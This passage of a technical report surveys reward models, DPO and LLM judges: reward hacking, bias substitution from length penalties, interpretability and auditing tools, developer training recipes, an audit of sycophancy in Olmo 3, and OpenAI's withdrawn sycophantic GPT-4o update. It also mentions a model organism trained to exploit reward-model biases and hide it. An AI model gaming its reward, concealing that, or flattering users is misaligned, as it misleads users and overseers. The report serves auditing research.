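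*CDRRM* attributes reward hacking partly to the opacity of scalar reward models, but its benchmark scores can't show that rubrics prevent it. The gpt-oss-120b experiment tested this directly. The gold standard wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge used these rubrics during its own training and while training the policies. Rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 and the trained judge's from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still hacked the reward.

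That result doesn't rule out every use of rubrics. The judge gave one overall score after reading the whole rubric. Other systems check each criterion separately and add up the results, which could make it harder for an answer that meets none of them to score well. The researchers also didn't combine rubrics with a reasoning judge. But a rubric only lists what to look for, and a policy can still exploit a judge that wrongly concludes an answer meets the criteria.

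### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

Developers often respond to reward hacking by correcting the particular bias that the policy exploited. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this can redirect the policy towards a different bias. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against the explicit reward model that leads RewardBench 2, and subtracted a penalty for length:

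new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The training runs used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. The policy also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

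One likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer. With λ at 4, a seven-token phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" lowers the score by 0.28 points, and reward models already tend to score flat statements above hedged ones, as Fein and colleagues found in their bias tests. The policy may therefore be dropping hedges because confident statements score higher, or just because shorter answers do. Either way, users get an overconfident model from a change meant only to shorten its answers. Asking the original model for equally short answers and measuring their confidence would help separate the two explanations.

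A test on fixed answers can miss this completely. A common way to correct a length bias is to estimate how strongly the score depends on length across a set of answers and subtract that dependence. This guarantees that the corrected score has no linear dependence on length across those answers. But the trained policy produces different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed only on the fixed answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer.

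The problem applies to implicit rewards as well as explicit reward models. For example, Chen and colleagues greatly improved their policies' win rates by applying a length penalty to DPO's implicit reward, but win rates don't measure whether the policies also became overconfident.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction on answers from at least two policies after best-of-N or training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Best-of-N makes this practical because it requires no new training run. Of the 30 published corrections they reviewed, none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating or strengthening another.

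## Inspecting what a reward model, a DPO model or a judge has learned

Lambert wanted to keep reward models partly so that people could study them, but the scores in the dog-walking sentence stayed unexplained. Researchers have since built much better tools. Some need only a reward model's scores, some need its weights, and others work on DPO models, judges or the preference data. These tools let us test the claim that a model with a single output is easier to inspect.

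### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, ranked high on RewardBench and were built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code. Because the search scores every token instead of sampling, it can't miss the highest- or lowest-scoring one-token answer.

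The smallest model, built on Gemma 2 2B, gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", and "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE" and "bliss" scored nearly as high. "Hitler", "murderers" and "ransomware" all scored below −9.3, but "pathologist" and "blacks" both scored −9.25.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 13.8-point gap between "LOVE" and "blacks" means people would prefer the first answer about a million times as often as the second. No preference dataset is large enough to establish such odds, so the model must be extrapolating, and the words' ranking is more informative than the gaps between their scores.

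Christian and colleagues compared the rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between people, things and ideas that have Wikipedia pages. The reward models broadly agreed with the volunteers, but they systematically undervalued references to groups such as "Black people", "Jews" and "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that this is a side effect of harmlessness training. Labellers reject hateful answers, which often name these groups, so a reward model could learn to penalise the names instead of the hatred. A token search can't confirm this explanation because it shows only the scores.

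The ten models also differed a great deal from one another, even when they came from the same developer. Auditing one reward model is therefore a poor substitute for auditing another, even if their benchmark scores are close.

One-word answers, like the dog-walking sentence, are unlike most of the text that reward models train on. Christian and colleagues partly addressed this problem by searching for high- and low-scoring sequences of several tokens, using an optimisation method from research on attacking chatbots. They found the same broad patterns. Those sequences are still far from ordinary answers, so an auditor would want to confirm any finding with full sentences.

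### Values that come from the base model

Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the base model caused the difference.

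The researchers used lists of words that psychologists have sorted by theme. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals and abilities, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. They scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This matters because a model that scored "success" highly whatever the question would have ranked it high in both cases.

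The difference is moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models, so communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups. The two groups also scored words about authority, loyalty and sanctity differently, but these differences did not reverse with the question, so they are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

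To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and preference pairs. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training on 77,000 pairs, and then stayed roughly constant. When they trained on different amounts of data from another dataset, the gap largely disappeared only with about 100,000 pairs or more.

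That figure is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between Qwen and either of the others. Two outside models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this term may also preserve its values. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and full training might remove the difference sooner.

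These results complicate Lambert's proposal to train a reward model just to find out what is in the preference data. A developer with 20,000 pairs who built the reward model on Llama might conclude that the labellers valued freedom, when much of that preference came from the base model. Training on the same pairs from two or three base models would help, because a preference that appears in all the resulting reward models is more likely to come from the data. The origin of a preference matters less to an auditor who wants to know what a particular reward model will reward, because the inherited values are part of the signal that the policy will train on.

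### The same search on an implicit reward

For one-word answers, an implicit reward takes less compute to search than an explicit one. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token at once, so an auditor needs only one pass through the policy and one through the reference model. An explicit reward model built on Gemma needs about 256,000 passes, one for each token.

The tuned model's probabilities alone are less useful. When Christian and colleagues tried them in 2025, common openings such as "The" and "A" dominated the results. Dividing by the reference model's probabilities should remove much of this effect, but the log of the ratio can be enormous for a token that neither model would ever produce, because a change from one extremely small probability to another can still be large in relative terms.

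Christian and colleagues' 2026 paper fixes this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. If p is the first model's probability and q is the second's,

mixture-weighted log-ratio = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect.

| Answer | p | q | Log-ratio | Mixture-weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.633 |
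| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.439 |
| Stray code fragment | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |
| Rare dangerous answer | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.003 |

The raw log-ratio ranks the code fragment first, while the weighted version ranks "Freedom" first and scores the fragment close to zero. To check that the formula detects real changes, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority. The weighted score recovered those words better than any other measure they tried.

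They then treated Gemma 2 2B as the reference model and Llama 3.2 3B as the policy. This is mathematically valid because any language model can be treated as the tuned version of another for some reward. Of the about 85,500 tokens in both vocabularies, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above only a symbol for bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion, and the gap generally grew with model size.

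The split between agency and communion also appeared in the pretrained versions of the two small models, so it began before either company tuned its model on preferences. But the comparison was between two model families, and its results include differences in formatting as well as values. The direct test of what DPO has taught a policy would be to compare it with its own reference model, which Christian and colleagues did not do.

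The weighting can make a safety audit miss rare harms. In the last row of the table, training made the dangerous answer a thousand times as likely, but it ranks far below "Freedom" because it is still rare. An auditor looking for rare harms should use the raw log-ratio and apply it only to answers that make sense.

### Following the reward through the network

An explicit reward model has an advantage for an auditor who has its weights. Its final layer has only one output, so a single direction in the space of hidden states determines the reward. A DPO policy has a separate direction for every token in its vocabulary. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the single direction to adapt tools built for ordinary language models.

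Each layer of the network adds its output to a running total, and the final total is the hidden state that produces the reward. Apart from a rescaling step, the reward is therefore a sum of contributions:

reward = w · input + w · output of layer 1 + … + w · output of last layer + constant

Here w is the reward direction. If the Ramaphosa answer in the South African pair scores 1.0 higher than the Zuma answer, an auditor might find that the first half of the network contributes 0.1 of the difference, the next quarter 0.2 and the last quarter 0.7.

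Nadaf applied the method to an older Skywork model and to ArmoRM. In the Skywork model, half of the final difference between two responses typically appeared only after about 90% of the layers. In both models, part of the last layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

Nadaf used activation patching to test whether the last layer makes the decision. The test swaps one component's output between the chosen and the rejected response, reruns the rest of the network and measures how much the reward changes. The size of a component's contribution did not predict the size of this change, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one pair, the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but swapping part of the first layer changed the reward by 30 points.

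Nadaf patched only one pair for each of three categories in each model, so these averages are rough. The effect in the first layer is also not very surprising, since a swap there probably amounts to changing the input text. Patching shows that a component affects the result, but not that it encodes a preference. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat a list of large contributions as an explanation.

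Nadaf also computed directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, and added each one to the Skywork model's hidden states. The reward rose linearly, by about one point per unit of "agreement". This may not reflect sycophancy, because "confidence" and "hedging" also raised the reward, although they are close to opposites. The six directions may share some other quality. For every concept, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's alignment with w, roughly what arithmetic alone would give if the added direction reached the final layer almost unchanged. The intervention therefore added little to what the alignment had already shown.

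### Breaking the reward into readable parts

The numbers in a hidden state are usually hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list in which only a few entries, called features, are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM that computes its score from these features:

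reward = sum of (strength of each feature × weight of that feature)

They trained the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layers of Llama 3 models, taken at the ends of sentences. They then removed the upper layers and trained the rest as a reward model on ordinary preference pairs. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. GPT-4o read passages that activated each feature and then named it.

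One feature with a negative weight is labelled "harmful actions and advice", and one of its example passages is about deleting the evidence of a hack. Another feature, with a positive weight, is labelled "ethical considerations", but one of its three example passages is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An auditor who read only the label would think the model was rewarding ethics and miss that it may also be rewarding polite sign-offs.

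To test whether a feature controls the score, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature. The scores of safe responses to unsafe requests rose, and other scores barely moved. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, changing one weight can affect only the answers on which that feature is active, so the experiment mainly shows where the feature is active. This supports the claim that the feature is specific to safe responses, but the feature could be responding to the typical wording of refusals.

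In this comparison, SARM was no less accurate for having readable features. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while a conventional Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.8. Both scores are well below the leading reward model's 84.1.

An autoencoder that finds its own features may not find the one an auditor cares about. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, reserve a feature for each attribute they want to study, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. For length, natural differences in word count teach the feature what to track, and rewritten answers, some longer and some shorter, fix which way it points. They then find the direction C in which hidden states vary with the attribute and subtract some of it from the reward direction:

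new w = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

Suppose w is (3, 4) and C is (1, 0). With λ at 1, the new w is (0, 4), so movement along C no longer affects the reward. Liu and colleagues set λ separately for each attribute, choosing the value that changed the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, the method uses the answers and their scores to choose which edits to apply, without knowing which answers people preferred.

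Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench and by 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. On a set of Arena votes selected for conflicts over style, the gain was 18.0 points. Unlike the similar edits by Fein and colleagues, these did not require naming the bias in advance.

Liu and colleagues also used the original and edited versions of one reward model for best-of-N sampling and to train two small policies. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers produced with the edited version to be less padded, less sycophantic and similar in quality. Few inspection studies provide such direct evidence that an edit affects a trained policy. The edit could still have caused a shift to a bias that these measures don't cover, such as the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues found after a length correction.

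A concept bottleneck makes a reward model easier to interpret by computing the whole score from a few named qualities. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as a weighted sum of ten concept scores, including correctness, verbosity, honesty and safety. The weights depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more for a mathematics question than for a request for a poem.

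The concept scores need their own training labels, which GPT-4o provided by comparing the two responses in each UltraFeedback pair on all ten concepts. Labelling every concept for every pair would be expensive in practice, so Laguna and colleagues tested ways of choosing which labels to collect. The model's concept scores improved faster when they chose the labels expected to reduce its uncertainty most than when they chose labels at random, while accuracy on overall preferences was about the same.

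An auditor can read exactly how much each concept contributed to a score, but still has to find out what the concept scores measure. "Helpfulness" is almost as vague as "better", and a network could predict it partly from length. The concept scores are also accurate only as predictions of GPT-4o's opinions. This small workshop study leaves open whether a policy trained on such a reward would behave better.

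### Explanations that have to pass a test

Inspecting features or concepts requires access to a model's weights or a model specially designed for it. Given two responses and their scores, a language model can instead propose, in plain words, what the reward model rewarded. Such proposals are easy to produce but often wrong, so the useful methods test them.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed explanation in both directions. Suppose the explanation is "warns that the information may be out of date". A language model adds such a warning to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the response's score and the second should lower it. He and colleagues then use DPO to train the explainer, with explanations that passed both tests as the chosen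 responses and ones that didn't as the rejected responses.

The table shows the share of explanations that passed both tests for three reward models.

| Reward model | Earlier method | GPT-4o | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, Llama 3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

Training improves the explainers, which have only 4 to 12 billion parameters. But more than half of even the best explainer's statements fail at least one test, and these may sound as convincing as the ones that pass. An auditor should rerun the tests on any explanation that matters. Even a pass is not conclusive, because a rewrite that adds a warning also makes the response longer, and the length could explain the result.

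The same approach can search for biases that no one has thought to test. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose biases and refine them over several rounds, in a process modelled on evolution. They report that the method recovered known biases and showed that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing or invented facts. Refining the proposals worked better than generating many at once and keeping the best.

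He et al. used the biases they found to improve the reward model. They added each bias to rejected responses, checked that the chosen responses were still better, and trained the model further on these pairs. This training made the model more robust on two benchmarks for such biases.

### Are a judge's reasons the real ones?

LLM judges supply explanations without extra tools. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether these explanations depend on information that should make no difference. In most of their experiments, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, and five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared them. The judges saw the paraphrases without labels, with labels naming a language model or an older program as the author, or with meaningless badges.

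With a simple prompt, the judges almost never called the paraphrases equal, even without labels. They picked one and gave a reason for preferring it. When the researchers showed false labels and then corrected them, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the texts stayed the same.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations changed greatly when labels appeared, even if the verdict didn't, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is hard to accept because, by their formula, the vectors representing the two explanations' meanings would have to point in largely opposite directions, which is unlikely for two comments on the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure they also define. The changed verdicts are more convincing evidence of the labels'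 effect.

Another experiment padded one summary with redundant text. With the simple prompt, the judges' choices shifted towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the prompt listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria to consider before deciding, the shift was 9 to 14 points, and more of the explanations cited the padding as a strength. Listing criteria can therefore make a biased verdict look better justified without reducing the bias.

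A stricter procedure worked better. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and the system locks them before the judge scores the summaries using only those notes. This reduced the shift caused by padding to at most 2 points, and the judges changed their verdicts after a label correction only 5% to 22% of the time. Part of the improvement comes from ties, which the judges declared for 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs. The procedure connects the verdict to evidence that a reader can check, but the judge still chooses what to quote.

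The study's percentages may not apply to current judges, because it tested small, fairly old judges only on summaries and gives no confidence intervals. Its results still show how easily a model can produce a fluent reason for a choice that had little to do with the text.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's explanations to find possible biases, which it then tests separately. The method starts with seven known biases. A larger model rewrites the wrong answer in a pair to add one of these biases, and the judge compares the two answers. When the judge picks the wrong one, it has to explain its choice in more depth, and the larger model looks for new biases in that explanation. The researchers then add each suspected bias to the wrong answers in JudgeBench and keep it if the judge makes more mistakes than before. Confirmed biases go into the next round.

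The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that exactly match a source text. The confirmed biases raised error rates by 6.9 points on average. The largest increase, 11.1 points, was in mathematics, where the judges had made the fewest mistakes.

Some of these biases are probably not real. BiasScope keeps a candidate if the error rate rises at all, and on a benchmark of about 350 items, chance alone could produce a rise for many harmless candidates. The weakest judge, which started close to guessing, had the most confirmed biases. The average increase is also somewhat inflated, because Lai and colleagues selected the biases and measured their effects on the same benchmark. Using a second benchmark for the final measurement would fix this.

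Stronger judges have the same problem. Lai and colleagues used the method to build a harder version of JudgeBench, which they checked with strong models and by hand. Four of five leading models did no better than guessing on this version.

### Auditing the preference data

An auditor can also study the preference pairs instead of the trained model. This keeps the values that a reward model inherits from its base model from affecting the findings, and it works just as well if the developer plans to use DPO.

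*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) aims to find a short list of principles from which a language model could reconstruct the preference labels. A language model first proposes principles that might explain the choices. The algorithm then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests each against the labels and discards those that reproduce them poorly. The final measure is agreement, the share of pairs on which a judge following the list picks the same response as the original labeller. *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson (2025) also aims to learn readable descriptions of preference data.

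High agreement can be misleading because the judge may already favour the same answers as the labellers. Qwen3-8B judged fairly well without a rubric, so an auditor should first measure agreement with an empty list of principles. Different principles can also fit the same choices, as in the South African pair. To find out which principle the labellers followed, an auditor needs pairs on which the principles favour different answers, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

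In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) create preference labels with a record of how each was derived. Llama 3.3 70B assigns each prompt a topic and answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the prompt asks for ordered steps and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the topic and answers into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which response is chosen. For example, refusing to give instructions on a sensitive topic counts as a justified refusal, which ranks above harmful compliance.

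Anyone with the stored attributes can recompute every label without running the language model again. An automated logic checker also confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. Rerunning an ordinary judge only gives its verdict again, which doesn't show how it interpreted the prompt.

Lyu and Rahmani stress that a reproducible label can still be wrong. If the language model misreads a prompt, the rules will turn that mistake into a label just as reliably. The model failed to produce usable attributes for eight of the 200 prompts that people had annotated, and all eight were harmful prompts about self-harm.

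An auditor can find one flaw just by reading the rules. If a prompt asks for instructions on a sensitive topic, any informative answer that isn't mainly a refusal counts as harmful compliance, even if it describes a safe alternative. A bare refusal would therefore beat a response that many people would consider better. With an ordinary judge, an auditor might need hundreds of test cases to notice this flaw.

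Lyu and Rahmani also trained a policy with DPO on 465 of these pairs, using five random seeds. The refusal rate fell from 45.2% to 40.8% on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and from 86.1% to 85.0% on toxic prompts. These changes are small, and refusals are only a rough measure of safety, but they link a readable set of labels to the behaviour of a trained policy.

### How auditable each method is

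The table rates each method on the four senses of "auditable" from earlier in the report. "Trace" requires an intervention, not just a correlation.

| Method | Query any text | Read the standard | Trace the cause | Predict the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive token search | Yes, mostly one-word answers | Partly, as a ranked list | No | Untested |
| Mixture-weighted log-ratio | One-word answers, with both models | Partly, as a ranked list | No | Partly, since it uses the policy's probabilities |
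| reward-lens | Yes, with weights | No | Partly, by patching six pairs | Untested |
| SARM | Yes | Partly, if the labels are right | Final step only | Untested |
| BiasReducer | Yes, with weights | Named attributes only | Yes, by editing the reward direction | Small test on two policies |
| Concept bottleneck | Yes | Yes, but the concepts are broad | Final step only | Untested |
| RewardExplainer | Pairs of responses | Yes | Fewer than half pass both tests | Untested |
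| Judge's stated reasons | Yes | Yes, one case at a time | No | Untested |
| BiasScope | Pairs of responses | Yes | Yes, by rewriting, with a lenient threshold | Untested |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Pairs of responses, through a judge | Yes | No | Untested |
| Recorded derivations | Responses that the rules cover | Yes | Yes, from attributes to label | Small test of refusals |

A scalar reward model is easier to inspect in one important respect, because its single output gives an auditor who has the weights one direction to follow and edit. An auditor who has only the scores can still run token searches and rewriting tests, but rewriting tests also work on judges, and a token search takes far fewer passes on a DPO model.

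The last column is mostly empty because researchers usually inspect only the reward model or the judge. It is also the hardest to fill, since a policy can learn more than its training signal was meant to teach. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an extreme example for auditors to practise on. They trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it does so.

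## Evidence from deployed systems and audit exercises

Most of the inspection tools are for open, scalar reward models. How useful they would be on a commercial chatbot depends on what its developer used to train it, and developers' reports suggest scalar reward models are becoming less common.

### What developers say they use

In 2024, developers often combined the methods. For Llama 3, Meta trained a reward model on human comparisons, used it to pick the best of several sampled answers for supervised fine-tuning, and then ran DPO. Meta released the chat models but not the reward model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 was trained with DPO on pairs chosen by a GPT judge, then with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Tülu 3 also has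 a public reward model, which *SteerRM* (2026) lists as trained on a mix of public, synthetic and human-made preference data.

The institute relied less on reward models in its next family of models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes reward models for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, but the reward itself came from tasks with checkable answers. The reward models were used only to initialize the value function, the part of PPO that predicts how much reward an answer will earn. The 1- and 32-billion-parameter versions needed no reward model because they used GRPO, which has no value function.

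*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a recipe with no scalar reward model. Its reasoning model was trained with DPO on 200,000 pairs, in which Qwen3 32B generated the chosen answers and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter development model, supervised training on the chosen answers alone lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. In the reinforcement learning that followed, programs checked answers to tasks in mathematics, code and precise instruction following, while Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning switched off, scored general chat answers from 0 to 1.

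This kind of judge led to reward hacking in all of Liu and colleagues' training runs. The Olmo team also dropped the penalty for diverging from the reference model, yet reports no over-optimisation. General chat made up only about a fifth of the prompts, which may have limited any reward hacking. But the team's main chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, also uses an LLM judge, and an exploit that fooled the training judge might fool that one too.

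DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had found a neural reward model could be hacked in large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also gave up on models that score each reasoning step, partly for the same reason.

For requests that rules don't cover, such as an essay or personal advice, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the scalar reward model with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to answer and to judge at the same time, with only a small set of human annotations.

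This arrangement is awkward to audit because there is no separate reward model to download and the judge changes whenever the policy does. DeepSeek also trained several specialist models this way and then distilled them into one, so the finished model isn't identical to any of the judges that supplied the rewards.

NVIDIA still uses a separate reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one trained on 82,000 preference pairs, including human-annotated ones. Some pairs combine a deliberately bad answer from a strong model with a good answer from a weaker one, so that the reward model can't tell them apart too easily. Olmo 3's pairs instead take the good answer from the stronger model and the bad answer from the weaker one.

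NVIDIA trained Qwen3-235B as a generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), mostly on public human preference data. NVIDIA says it chose a generative model because such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones, which reduces the risk of reward hacking. It cites other groups' work for this claim and shows that its own judge improved on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test during training. Those tests use fixed answers, so they don't test for reward hacking, but judges that reason first held up best in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

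The same judge supplied the reward for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), where it compared every pair of answers to a prompt. With 16 answers per prompt, that would be 120 comparisons, each with written reasoning from a 235-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA also adjusted the rewards for length and gave a bonus to good, concise answers.

The online retailer Shopee trained a much smaller generative reward model, with 8 billion parameters, for its CompassMax-V3-Thinking model. Shopee froze this judge before reinforcement learning (*Each Prompt Matters*, 2025). Where a reference answer exists, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the judge rates its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. A frozen judge is easier to audit than DeepSeek's because anyone with its weights could later reproduce the verdicts that shaped the policy.

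| Model | Who labels preferences | Scalar reward model | How preferences reach the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | People | Yes, unreleased | Selection of answers for fine-tuning, then DPO |
| Tülu 3 | GPT judge | Yes, public | DPO |
| OLMo 2 | LLM judge | Two of four sizes | DPO |
| Olmo 3 | No one for most pairs; GPT-4.1 for some in the non-reasoning version | No | DPO, then reinforcement learning with a judge |
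| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mostly people | No, generative | Reinforcement learning |
| CompassMax-V3-Thinking | Existing preference data, plus 19,000 shopping examples | No, generative | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4 | A small set of people | No, the policy judges | Reinforcement learning with rubrics |

These reports are good evidence of what developers do but weak evidence of what works best. A company may change the base model, the data and the reward together between model generations, with no version that changes only the reward. Companies also choose what to publish. In mid-2024, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that people in industry had told him off the record that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% on average, though they did not agree on the tests. Ivison and colleagues' controlled comparison found that PPO's advantage was 0.7 points. The companies may have had better methods or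 used different tests, or they may have been wrong.

### An outside audit of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute publishes its training data and the model at each training stage, so outsiders can trace a fault to its source. Blank and colleagues traced sycophantic agreement this way in the 7-billion-parameter, non-reasoning version of Olmo 3. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, then pushed back with one of 11 messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. Reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

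About half of the DPO pairs came from the strong-over-weak method. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the weak model's answers became the chosen ones, reduced the rate to 0.6%. Pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 from a pool of 23 models produced less than half the increase of the full dataset.

The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why. Suppose the strong model wrote one of two answers and the weak model wrote the other. The probability that the strong model wrote A is

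strong(A) × weak(B) / (strong(A) × weak(B) + strong(B) × weak(A))

where strong(A) is the probability that the strong model gives answer A. This equals σ(score of A − score of B) if each answer's score is log(strong / weak). The score that best fits the labels therefore rewards whatever the strong model does more often, good or bad. Qwen3 32B gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which corresponds to a score of about +3.1 for giving in.

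Across 15 DPO models trained with different pairs of teachers, the log of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. The formula doesn't fully explain the result. Hardly any of the preference pairs contained pushback, so the trained model must have generalised from subtler differences between the two teachers' ordinary answers. Six other methods that train on chosen and rejected answers had at least as large an effect as DPO. An explicit reward model fitted to these preference pairs would have the same ideal score, so I expect it would carry the same risk, but the study didn't test one.

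Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples had a user correcting a fact, and the model did not wrongly give in to any of those corrections. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by a detection method made little difference. The researchers found the problem by testing the policy before and after DPO, then confirmed the cause by retraining with swapped labels. Few companies give outsiders the access needed for either step.

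### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the rewards. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how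 the model used memory and recent data.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 1.0 | 0.6 |
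| Thumbs signal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total with weights of 80% and 20% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Total with weights of 50% and 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Neither signal changes between the last two rows, but the policy would learn to flatter in one case and be frank in the other. So an auditor would have to examine the combined reward as well as its parts.

Before release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned with tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It decided to launch the model because users had liked it.

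The A/B test was a weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained the model on. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would likely do well on the test.

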